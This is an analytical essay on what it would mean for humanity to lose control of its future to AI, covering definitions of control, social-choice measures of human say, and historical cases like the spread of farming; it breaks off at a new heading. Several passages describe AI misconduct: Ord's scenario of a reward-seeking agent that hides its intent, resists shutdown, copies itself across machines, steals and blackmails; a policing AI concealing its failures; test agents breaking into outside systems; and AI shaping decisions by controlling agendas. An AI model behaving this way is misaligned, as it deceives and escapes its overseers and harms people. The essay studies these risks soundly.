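# What it means for humanity to lose control of its future

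## What do people mean when they warn that humanity could lose control of its future?

The warning that humanity could "lose control of its future" is a common way of stating what might go wrong with advanced artificial intelligence. It comes from the study of existential risk, the risk of events that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with only bad options. Some discussions of AI in that field focus on a single scenario, in which a superhuman system quickly wipes people out. Loss of control is a broader idea that covers slow changes as well as sudden ones, including futures in which people go on living, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide much that matters. People use the phrase to mean different things, and it isn't obvious that humanity controls its future now.

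Toby Ord, an Oxford moral philosopher who has done much to popularise the subject, has given conflicting answers on whether humanity already controls its future. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice* published in the magazine Nautilus, he writes, "Humanity is currently in control of its own fate." He adds that people, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, can choose their future. But in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a talk he gave in London in 2019, he said that humanity either "takes control of its destiny" and brings the risk down to a sustainable level, or destroys itself, which implies that it does not yet have control. Later in the same talk, however, he described humanity's future as "almost entirely within humanity's control".

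These statements are probably consistent, but only if "control" changes its meaning between them. When Ord compares people with chimpanzees, he means that no cleverer species decides what happens to humans, whereas humans do decide what happens to chimpanzees. When he says that humanity must take control, he is asking whether people will use that position. His risk estimates fit this reading. He puts the total natural risk at no more than about one in 10,000 per century and the emerging risks from new technology at roughly one in six over the coming century, so almost all of the danger comes from what people do. He sees no major obstacle to humanity lasting millions of generations, and he regrets that this isn't a global priority. So in Ord's view, humanity has the power to steer its future but mostly fails to use it. AI could take away that power, but not joint steering itself, because that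 has yet to begin.

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022), a chapter for a handbook on AI governance, starts from a more modest claim, listing "losing control of the future to AI systems" as one of five kinds of harm that AI might do. Whittlestone and Clarke write that human attempts to shape the world are currently the only goal-directed process influencing the future. If AI systems come to make more of the decisions, that will change, and people could lose some or all of their control. The worry assumes that automating most of the tasks in the economy, from managing infrastructure to running corporations, will become both possible and desirable, and that people will not understand the systems well enough to be sure that they are fully aligned with what their operators want.

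An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without malice or an obvious fault, because developers search by trial and error for a model that does well on some objective, and they don't necessarily know how it does so. The model may then do well on what they can measure without achieving what they care about. Whittlestone and Clarke imagine a city that deploys AI in law enforcement to make its neighbourhoods safer. Reported safety goes up, but only because the system is driving down complaints and hiding information about its failures. If people discover this after society has come to depend on such systems, correcting them may be very difficult or impossible. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano adds that a person can grow richer on paper without gaining any effective control over resources. He thinks people shape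 the world powerfully today by thinking and talking about the future they want, but he expects this influence to grow weaker and weaker compared with that of reasoning honed by trial and error.

The claim about the "only goal-directed process" is a modest one. Billions of people with conflicting aims could be the only purposeful force in history and still produce a history that none of them wanted. So Whittlestone and Clarke could be right about the present even if humanity as a whole has never been in charge of anything.

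By 2025 the phrase had reached writing on national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a process it calls erosion of control, in which people surrender authority to AI step by step without ever setting out to. A company lets AI guide its decisions because rivals that do so move faster. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up, and managers hand over whole departments and supply chains. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the infrastructure and markets that everyone depends on. Armed forces can't give up AI either, because a force without it would be outmatched.

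The driving force in this story is competitive pressure, meaning that practices that help a group outgrow or defeat its rivals tend to spread, whether or not anyone wants them to. Every manager in an industry may dislike the new way of working, but it still spreads if those who hold out lose their customers. This mechanism doesn't require AI, which is one reason the history of the pre-industrial world is relevant to the question.

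### Losing a system and losing the future

Hendrycks and his co-authors introduce loss of control as the possibility of losing control "over an AI system itself". Their account of erosion doesn't fit that description very well, because no system in it has to escape or disobey an order. Each one might do exactly what its owner asks, and people would still end up, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, as passengers in an economy they do not manage.

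Control of a system and control of the future are different. Developers control a system if they can direct it, correct it, keep it within the limits they have set, and shut it down. Control of the future concerns long-run trajectories, the broad courses civilisation could take over centuries and longer: how people live, what they value, and who holds power. Humanity has collective control if it, or people acting together for it, can choose among these trajectories and bring about the one chosen.

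Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computers. A developer can lose control of an agent in this way and shut it down a few days later without any change to the course of civilisation. Perfectly obedient systems, meanwhile, can still do enormous damage. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence lies in the raw power it would confer and in how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies. He thinks this danger has little to do with whether a "rogue" system gets out of control, and that confusing the two does practical harm, because many people find a rogue system implausible and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether.

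In some stories the first failure also leads to the second, which probably explains why people conflate the two. Ord tells one in the *Precipice* extract, about an agent far more intelligent than people that training has shaped to seek reward. Such an agent has an incentive to avoid being switched off, since it earns no reward while it is off, and to hide this until people can no longer resist. It gets onto the internet and leaves thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers. It takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and uses the money, or blackmail, to get people to act for it. From there it might design new weapons or manipulate the leaders of major powers. Ord means this to illustrate the minimum of what is possible, and he calls the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative". Whittlestone and Clarke suspect that a gradual takeover is more plausible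 than a sudden one, with people not quite realising what is happening until society depends on AI almost entirely.

### Who, over what, how much, and since when

Even with control of systems set aside, the warning is incomplete in four ways.

The warning doesn't specify who has the control. Ord treats humanity as something like a single agent that has been acting for 10,000 generations. Whittlestone and Clarke write of "humans", which could mean any number of people with conflicting aims. The difference matters in one of Ord's examples of existential catastrophe, a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime rules everywhere and can keep itself in power indefinitely. This is a case of lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as an institution or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. The regime's founders would be human, and they would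 have more control over the future than anyone before them, while everyone else, including every later generation, would have almost none. Whether humanity has lost control in that world depends on who counts as "humanity".

Writers also differ on what humanity would lose control over. Ord mostly discusses survival and keeping good options open, while Whittlestone and Clarke mean important decisions in the economy and society. A civilisation might get very good at avoiding extinction and still have no say in what family life or government will look like in five hundred years.

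Control also comes in degrees. *The choice transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the history of the universe as a succession of blind forces, with physics giving rise to evolution and evolution to culture. It concludes that people today cannot coordinate well enough to choose fully, which leaves room for partial control. Those who think humanity has partial control can simply say that AI might reduce it, but those who think humanity has had practically none need another way to describe the danger.

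Finally, whether humanity has lost control depends on what its future is compared with. Christiano compares it with the present, as do Whittlestone and Clarke. One could also compare it with the lives of hunter-gatherers, or with a future that humanity could have reached but didn't. These comparisons can give different results. People in an AI-run economy might have less say than people do today, about as much as their Stone Age ancestors had, and far less than they could have had if things had gone well.

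### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, discussed these gaps in a short note on the same forum. He argued that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided that farming would displace foraging or that slavery would become common, and nobody seems to have chosen the modern world either. In his view, as long as there are strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift, no generation really gets to choose what comes later. One kind of drift is value drift, in which what people care about changes without anyone deciding that it should, though Garfinkel thinks it played a smaller part in the past than technological and economic change. He allows for exceptions, since a group such as the early Christians can have a fairly lasting influence. But if the general claim is right, it is unclear what "losing control"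 of the future would mean.

He offered three replacements, each describing what might happen if people "mess up on AI". The first is that even the most powerful individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them. The second is that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world because it leaves so many of their preferences unmet. The third is that humanity may have a rare opportunity to coordinate strongly, take control of its future and lock various things in, and will miss it.

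Lock-in is the catastrophe in Ord's "world in chains", but in the missed-chance version it is how a generation would make a good choice last. Garfinkel noted that missing the chance is bad only if the people who had it would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

In a comment under the note, a reader objected that AI, even if it kills nobody, opens up futures that people today would endorse far less than the ones later humans would otherwise choose. Garfinkel agreed, but replied that the same was true of agriculture, judged by the values of hunter-gatherers. He also accepted that the AI transition could turn out much worse by present-day standards than the agricultural one did by theirs. But whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. The commenter conceded that he had been reading "humanity" as the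 people alive now, which had made the worry all about outcomes. People probably often make the same mistake when they talk about losing control of the future. Garfinkel uses the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live inside a simulation run by machines, to show how much control over the long-run future can differ from control over one's own life. The characters may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than people had twenty thousand years ago, but they certainly have much less over their own lives.

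Garfinkel also pointed out that all three of his versions could happen without misaligned AI, with systems that behave roughly as their users intend. He compared the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which failed much more because of politics than because of how engineers designed the bomb. He still thought that AI progress could conceivably lead to a future that is "super alienating and bad", and described himself as arguing "somewhat pedantically" against one way of framing the concerns. When asked whether he meant to cast doubt on technical alignment research, he said he was mostly trying to get the picture of the world right. But he thought that people who had assumed solving alignment would nearly guarantee human control should lower their expectations of that research somewhat, and perhaps expect more from work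 on coordination.

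## What would count as humanity controlling its future?

Testing Garfinkel's historical claim requires a standard of control that humanity could have either met or failed to meet. If control means getting exactly the future one wants, the claim is trivially true, because nobody has ever had that. Every generation has had some effect on what happens, even those that took up farming without planning to, so a standard that requires only this makes the claim trivially false.

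*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that writers on the subject often skip the question of what control is. It defines control as the ability to set and get goals. More precisely, an entity is in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can then reliably achieve them. People don't control the sunrise, because it would happen whatever they did. Someone who wins the lottery didn't control the draw, because they couldn't win reliably. What is attainable also changes over time. A Moon landing was out of reach for almost all of history, but had become attainable by the middle of the twentieth century.

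On this definition, a goal is a state of the world that the entity wants, or a set of such states. That makes control of the long-run future less absurd than it sounds, because it wouldn't require a detailed plan. For example, the goal that nobody is ever enslaved again leaves nearly everything else about the future open, but people could still succeed or fail at it.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal, though the two can overlap. The United States government set the goal of putting a man on the Moon, and it was also part of the system that did it, alongside companies and up to 400,000 workers. For humanity, the overlap is nearly total, because the people choosing the future are also the ones who have to change course.

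### The control loop

An office heating system shows how the parts fit together. Someone wants the building kept within two degrees of 20°C. A thermostat measures the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat, and switches the boiler on or off. Then it measures again to detect the effect of its last action. Chin and colleagues call these functions sensing, decision-making and intervention, which together make up the control loop. Each new measurement exposes the previous round's mistakes, so correction doesn't need a separate step. The decision-maker needs a decent model of its surroundings to predict which action will help.

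A working loop can still fail for lack of capacity. If the boiler is too weak for a blizzard, the room gets cold even though the thermostat makes all the right decisions. The same happens if the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who used the term "requisite variety" for the idea that a system needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it will face. They add that only the capacity a system will actually use counts. A powerful boiler limited to half power therefore counts as a weak one.

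Besides the loop, control has two more requirements. First, the entity must be able to set its own goals and change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing, which a thermostat can't do. Second, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must be compatible enough with the overall one. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and bonuses so that drivers pursuing their own goals also deliver the parcels. It doesn't need to control their every movement, or any goals that don't affect deliveries, such as learning the guitar.

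Much of this gets harder over centuries. The effects of a new institution or technology may take generations to show up, so the people who chose it die before anyone can measure them. Their successors may also want something else. Being in control includes being able to reset the goal, so humanity is still in control if they deliberately change course. Value drift doesn't count as control, though it could look very similar to a deliberate change from the outside.

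Chin and colleagues also distinguish being in control generally from being in control of a particular goal. On their definition, an entity is in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and the entity has a system available that can reliably achieve it. It can control one goal and not another, even where one is a sub-goal of the other. Their example of a working loop at the scale of humanity is the ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. The ban is good evidence of control over one goal, but very little evidence about whether humanity could choose what kind of civilisation to be.

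Some social theorists would reject this whole approach. Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody can command a social system from outside, only perturb it, and they regard control as a fantasy that is collapsing. Chin and colleagues reply that by control they mean something very close to what these critics recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions it operates in. This seems to me only partly right if control has to be reliable, since one can perturb a system without getting a particular result from it.

 

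Controlling the future doesn't require controlling every detail of it. A shepherd with a good dog can move a flock to another field without directing each sheep. Similarly, a civilisation could steer away from slavery or permanent war without planning anyone's life.

### Is humanity the kind of thing that can be in control?

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity differs from an organised group in kind as well as in size. Unlike a company, which has a board, a strategy and people who check the results, humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals, so far as it has any, emerge as billions of people and countless institutions trade, argue and imitate one another. Chin and colleagues therefore describe control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future it will live in.

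They nonetheless think that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" through history, which is nearly the opposite of Garfinkel's view. The disagreement probably comes partly from how they attribute goals, since they allow an entity's goals to be vague, unspoken, or inferred from its behaviour. For example, nobody gave the field of mathematics the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but an observer can see that mathematicians collectively pursue it.

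Inferring goals from behaviour is reasonable in mathematics but risky when applied to humanity. Suppose that competition pushes societies towards bigger populations and stronger armies for several thousand years. An observer using this method could conclude that humanity wanted big populations and strong armies, got them, and was in control throughout. Almost any history would count as control by that standard. To avoid this, a standard needs evidence of what people wanted that doesn't come from the outcome, and evidence that they would have got something different if they had wanted something different.

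The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, an agent represents how the world is, has motivations about how it should be, and can act on the two together. Even a small robot that sets toppled cylinders upright on a table can qualify. Groups can qualify too, but only if they form attitudes coherent enough to act on, which is harder than it looks.

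A group's majority views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. For example, three blocs of countries might be considering a treaty to ban a technology. All agree that they should sign if, and only if, the technology is dangerous enough and inspectors could detect cheating. The first bloc believes both conditions are met. The second thinks the technology is dangerous enough but that inspection would fail, and the third thinks inspection would work but that the danger is exaggerated. A majority then believes that each condition is met, but a majority also opposes the treaty.

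List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it must accept any consistent opinions from the members, give each member equal weight, and settle every proposition in the same way from the members' views on that proposition alone. Organised groups avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. They might vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, or send an inconsistent set of decisions back for revision. Courts and companies have procedures for this, so they can act on a single view over time.

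A group agent in List and Pettit's sense needs ways to keep its goals and judgments consistent, and humanity has hardly any. Governments can jointly pledge to cut emissions while subsidising fossil fuels, and no body has the authority to make them choose between the two. So humanity is probably not a group agent, although many groups within it are and it might become one.

This doesn't by itself settle the matter in Garfinkel's favour, because people can do things together without forming a single agent. The governments that protected the ozone layer, for example, needed only enough agreement on that one problem. Collective control requires that people can act together for humanity when its long-run future is at stake, which they might manage through treaties and shared norms. But they do need some way to notice where things are heading and change direction together.

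### Understanding, concern and coordination

*On the emergence of history's reins* gives a more practical account of what that would take. It describes a "choice transition", a possible future shift after which deliberate steering would shape the main forces in history. Steering at that level requires a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition that understands how new forces emerge, cares significantly about long-run consequences, and can coordinate to bring about what it thinks is good. The essay concludes that, at the global scale, the world falls far short on all three.

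Humanity falls only partly short in understanding, concern for the long term, and coordination, and each could improve or worsen. Hunter-gatherers didn't know how big the world was, and people made cheese long before they had heard of bacteria. People today understand much more, but still can't predict what a new technology will do to society over a century. Most care mainly about the near future, but few care only about that. They can coordinate to run mass vaccination campaigns, but still get into arms races that leave every side worse off.

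How much each of these abilities helps probably depends on the others. Governments in an arms race may see where it leads and dread it, but continue anyway because they have no way to make binding agreements. A well-coordinated world with poor foresight might do even worse, since it could commit everyone to the same mistake. Better forecasting alone may therefore do little for humanity's control if the main obstacle is poor coordination.

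Many people with competing preferences could steer the world if they were good at anticipating trouble and agreeing to avoid it. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate might be able to do this. A single ruler could steer it too, and the essay's list of possible steerers includes an immortal dictator and an AI overlord. Either could have excellent foresight, great concern for the distant future and no coordination problems. The three requirements describe what it takes for somebody to steer, but whether humanity is steering depends on who has a say.

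### Measuring who has a say

Social choice theory offers a way to define humanity's control over its future precisely. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the theory as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise, and applies it to how the public could direct AI systems. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, use it to examine how much people still decide once AI systems take part in decisions.

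Moon and Boudreaux model a decision-making body by its coalitions. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if the body adopts whatever all the coalition's members prefer, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who is in them.

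An example, not taken from RAND, illustrates what such measures detect. A body of five members decides by simple majority, so its minimal decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. AI systems then replace the human members one at a time.

| Humans | AIs | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
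| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still pass any decision on their own, but only if they all agree. If they split two to one and the AIs vote together, the AIs choose which side wins. With three AI members, the two humans can't pass anything unless at least one AI joins them, while the AIs can pass anything without a human vote. Each replacement changes the seat count by one, so counting seats doesn't show when people lose the power to decide on their own. That happens at the third replacement, even though it removes only one all-human trio and the first removes six.

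The voting rule also matters. If the body needed four votes out of five to pass a proposal, two humans could still block any change, but they couldn't choose a direction without other members' votes.

Replacing people with AI members combines two of the mechanisms in the RAND model, because fewer humans take part and AI systems gain decision-making power. The remaining mechanism, agenda control, works even if no AI votes. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview about the work, Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three because people never learn of the options an AI has left out. Suppose three humans rank three plans. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An AI that only draws up a shortlist of two can get any of the plans adopted by choosing which one to omit. Counting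 human voters would not reveal this, because humans cast every vote.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux thinks people might be unable to recover from this, partly because of the lost skills and dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe, and partly because the AIs would have to agree to hand power back. On the standard definition, though, a human dictator also forms a single minimal coalition, and so does an entire population that acts only by unanimous consent. The formal condition therefore doesn't show that humans have lost control unless we also know who is in the coalition.

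Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, in areas such as democratic government and the military. This could protect human control within an institution, but humanity as a whole doesn't choose its future by voting on a list of options. Even if people held every seat in every cabinet and boardroom, competitive pressure could still lead to outcomes they didn't want.

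### A weak standard and a strong one

By a weak standard, humanity controls its future if history would have gone differently had enough people chosen differently. The standard is weak because nobody needs to have foreseen or wanted the difference. For example, a farmer who clears a field may change the next thousand years without having any view about them.

Even so, humanity could fail to meet this standard. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the ways people influence large systems, such as voting and consumer choice. If an economy no longer needed people's work or responded to their spending, and governments no longer depended on their support, their choices might have hardly any effect on humanity's future.

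On a strong standard, people choose the long-run trajectory and get it. They must have had real alternatives, some idea of how these differed, and a way of settling on one. The result must also depend on their choice, so if they had chosen another attainable trajectory, they would probably have got that instead. A society that wanted to industrialise and did so would not meet this standard if its rivals would have forced it to industrialise anyway. The standard doesn't require unanimity or a world government, and many of the details can still come as a surprise. Many possible cases fall between the two standards, with people steering some things for a few decades and others not at all.

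The strong standard is awkward to apply across generations, because one generation's control over the future can reduce the control of later ones. *On the emergence of history's reins* quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* that an age that could shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, even if it gave them wonderful machines. Locking in any goal, even a good one, raises the same problem, because humanity as a whole would keep control only if later people could still change the goal.

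## Has humanity ever chosen its long-run course?

Twelve thousand years ago almost everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and today almost nobody does. The change to farming brought kings, taxes, slavery and epidemics. Garfinkel puts farming first among his examples of changes that nobody decided on. It is a good case to start with because it left a great deal of physical evidence, including thousands of skeletons.

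### How farming replaced foraging

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, attributes the spread of farming to competition between communities. Farmed land yields more food than the same area of wild land, so it could support more people. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* points out that settled life also shortens the time between births, which makes a population grow faster. When farmers fought hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. The hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming, or die.

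The advantage needn't have been large. A population that grows by 0.1% a year gains only about 3% in thirty years, which nobody without a census would notice. After 4,000 years it is more than fifty times as big. If its neighbours' numbers have stayed level, they are by then a small minority, even if nobody set out to replace them.

This process could happen without anyone wanting a world of farmers. A band that disliked farming could refuse to do it, but that would only leave more land for neighbours who farmed. Even if all the foragers in a region had agreed never to plant anything, they couldn't have kept the world as it was, because people took up farming independently in several places, including the Near East, China and Mexico. Only a worldwide agreement would have worked, and as Assadi says, that was impossible with Stone Age technology.

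The change was also too slow for anyone to see. The earliest evidence of crops in South Asia dates from about 8,500 years ago, at Mehrgarh in present-day Pakistan. Farming became the main way of life in the fertile north only about 4,000 years ago, roughly 180 generations later, and took even longer in the south. A family that planted some barley was only deciding, perhaps sensibly, how to feed itself the next year.

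In Europe, ancient DNA supports the idea that farmers displaced foragers. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was more closely related to southern Europeans than to three hunter-gatherers who lived there at about the same time. So farming seems to have arrived largely with migrants, not just through locals copying the technique. The DNA doesn't show that the migrants fought for the land, however, and other genetic work suggests that farmers and hunter-gatherers had children together. Assadi claims only that competition is a plausible reading of the evidence.

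### Were the first farmers worse off?

Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. But he thinks most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have, partly because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. This claim about health is harder to establish than the claim that nobody chose farming.

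Much of the evidence comes from height. Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults, so a fall in height suggests that childhood got harder. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 separate analyses, covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. In South Asia, men became about 9 cm shorter after food production began, according to an estimate in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. It found that growth was impaired after farming arrived, then gradually recovered over 6,000 years.

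Teeth record hardship too. When a small child is seriously ill or underfed, enamel may stop forming for a while, which leaves a visible line or pit. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* summarises a study of the Nile Basin which found that the frequency of these defects rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. The Nile researchers blamed seasonal food shortages and denser settlement, which helped infections spread. Early farmers also ate a narrower range of nutrients and faced a greater risk of famine, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*.

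But people may have begun to shrink before they began to farm. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* describes a broad fall in body size around the end of the last Ice Age, which in many regions came before farming. Genes probably also account for some of the height difference between foragers and farmers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used more than 500,000 genetic variants to predict the heights of ancient Europeans, and the predicted heights fell steeply with the arrival of farming. If Europe's first farmers came from a shorter population, some of their shortness isn't evidence of poor health.

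Even a real loss of growth doesn't have to mean that life got worse in every way. In the central Mediterranean, where early farmers were also small, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found signs that fertility and population rose as farming arrived. People may therefore have grown less because their bodies put more energy into having children or fighting infection. Some early farmers also seem to have done well. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* compared teeth from Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement in Turkey that began around 7100 BC, with those of people who lived before farming. The enamel defects at Çatalhöyük were less severe, and the skeletons there suggest that children grew about as well as well-nourished children do now.

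Archaeologists also disagree about what a damaged skeleton means. Disease takes time to mark bone, so a frail child who dies within days of falling ill leaves an unmarked skeleton, while a tougher child may live for years with the marks. Cemeteries also contain only people who died, and those who died at a given age were probably sicker than those who lived on. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, review this problem, known as the osteological paradox, and explain that healthier populations can leave sicker-looking skeletons. They find that researchers most often acknowledge the paradox and then interpret the bones much as before. Comparing two populations doesn't remove the problem, because they may differ in ways nobody can observe.

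The marks do give some information about health, though. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of Ancestral Puebloans, in what is now the American Southwest, that found a higher risk of dying among people with enamel defects. Porous patches in the skull are another standard sign of poor health in ancient remains, but doctors rarely look for them in living people. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* found that these patches predict markers of immune function in adults.

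Childhood probably got harder in many early farming communities, though not in all. We can't tell from height and teeth whether foragers would have judged the farmers' world worse by their own values. Garfinkel's claim doesn't depend on the answer, because the spread of farming would still have been something nobody chose even if the first farmers had all been tall and healthy.

### States and factories

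Farmers grew grain that rulers could count, store and tax, and taxes could pay for soldiers. Once some communities had organised themselves this way, neighbours that did not do the same risked conquest. Individual rulers could decide whether to go to war, but they had no say in whether kingship would spread across the world. Garfinkel's list of unchosen changes also includes increasingly complex states, the spread of disease, and stricter social hierarchies and gender divisions.

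The industrial revolution happened much faster, and many people understood that a large change was under way, but it still began with narrow aims. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine of 1712 to pump water out of mines, and the mill owners of northern England wanted to make cloth more cheaply. They weren't aiming for big cities, small families or a warmer climate. *On the emergence of history's reins* similarly argues that people in the 1870s probably weren't hoping for their great-great-grandchildren to have a world of nuclear weapons and social media.

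Countries that industrialised later could see roughly what industrialisation would lead to. Japan's leaders studied Western factories and armies after 1868, set out to build their own, and succeeded. But the United States had used warships to press Japan into opening its ports in the 1850s, and the new leaders feared that a weak country would lose its independence. They therefore had much more choice about how to industrialise than about whether to do it.

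### The result of human action

The idea that people build societies without planning them is much older than the debate about AI. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave it its best-known form in 1767, when he wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his account, the first man to claim a field for his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, nor did the first to follow a leader see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy and arrogant people would later exploit.

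Ferguson distrusted stories about great founders, such as Romulus at Rome and Lycurgus at Sparta. He thought these men had probably led people who already leaned towards the same institutions as they did, and that later generations mistook the outcome for a plan. He also argued that grand plans fail because anyone who makes schemes for other people will meet opposition from everyone who has schemes of their own.

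Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, explains this reason in almost mechanical terms. In *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, he describes history as the combined effect of countless wills pulling in different directions. If one tug pulls a barge north and another pulls it east with equal force, the barge goes north-east, where neither tug was heading. Similarly, Engels writes, people frustrate one another's wishes, and the outcome is "something which no one willed".

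Engels denied that this makes people's wills count for nothing. Each one contributes to the result, just as the barge would change course if one of the tugs let go. He therefore describes a world that meets the weak standard of control but not the strong one. He also thought that economic conditions were decisive in the end, though politics, law and religion often determined the form that historical struggles took.

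In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action has results nobody expected. His paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, includes the obvious answers, ignorance and error. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other effects, or feel that their basic values require them to act whatever happens. Merton's most interesting case is a prediction that changes what it predicts. Marx expected wealth to become more concentrated and the masses poorer, but socialist preaching helped workers to organise, which slowed or prevented some of what he had predicted. If Merton is right, better forecasting won't fully solve the problem, since people react to forecasts. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are bad.

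Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for forty years, applies a similar idea to technology in *Are We Losing Control?*. He says he used to see the things he designed as purely the product of his own decisions, a view he now calls "digital creationism". He thinks engineers are more like a source of mutations. The tools and programs they already have shape what they make, and users decide what survives. Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, but nobody copies a boat that sank on its first voyage, so one could say that the sea designs them. Similarly, Lee suspects that teenagers have shaped Facebook more than its engineers have. He concludes that we can't be losing control because we don't have it.

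His argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. Fishermen wanted boats that float and got them partly because the others sank, so selection can serve people's goals as well as frustrate them. Lee also thinks society can nudge technology through incentives, penalties and public education, and he points out that gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. But if people can reliably steer a supertanker where they want, they control it. His examples mostly show that designers have less control than they think, but a society could still have a fair amount.

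The physicist Tom Murphy is more pessimistic. In *The Ride of Our Lives*, he compares humanity to children on an amusement park ride whose car has an ornamental steering wheel. He thinks anything that gives a short-term competitive advantage will come to dominate. Farming and Japan's industrialisation both fit this rule very well.

### Technology or culture?

Murphy's rule is too strong as it stands. If the most advantageous option always won out, societies with similar technology and surroundings should end up much alike, and they often don't. Assadi gives the example of civilian nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and using more of it could help their economies.

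In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Garfinkel said that technological and economic change had altered the world much more than drifting values had. A reader replied in the discussion with an older example, saying that over centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even in southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Factory farming is plausibly one of the larger sources of suffering that people cause, so this difference is not trivial.

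Garfinkel accepted the example. He agreed that more or less random differences between cultures can be very important and long-lasting, as with a mainly Christian Europe and a mainly Muslim Middle East. But he thought that technology and economics matter more over long enough periods. He guessed that the average human societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic change, "at least in intuitive terms".

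Garfinkel explained this by selection. The technology available at a given time favours certain kinds of society, which then emerge more often and last longer. People took up farming first, and their new way of life was a significant part of why they then became less egalitarian and more in favour of slavery. He added that random drift might become relatively more important if selection weakened in future.

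Nobody can rerun those 11,000 years, and there is no agreed unit for measuring differences between societies, so "less than half" is only a considered guess. Garfinkel and his reader may both be right, because technology could explain most of the change in the average society while culture explains much of the variation around it.

Culture could be a powerful cause without giving humanity control, since nobody planned for Indians and Chinese to eat differently. But the example counts against Murphy, because it suggests that competition leaves some things undecided for centuries, and those may be the things people can steer.

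### Deliberate attempts

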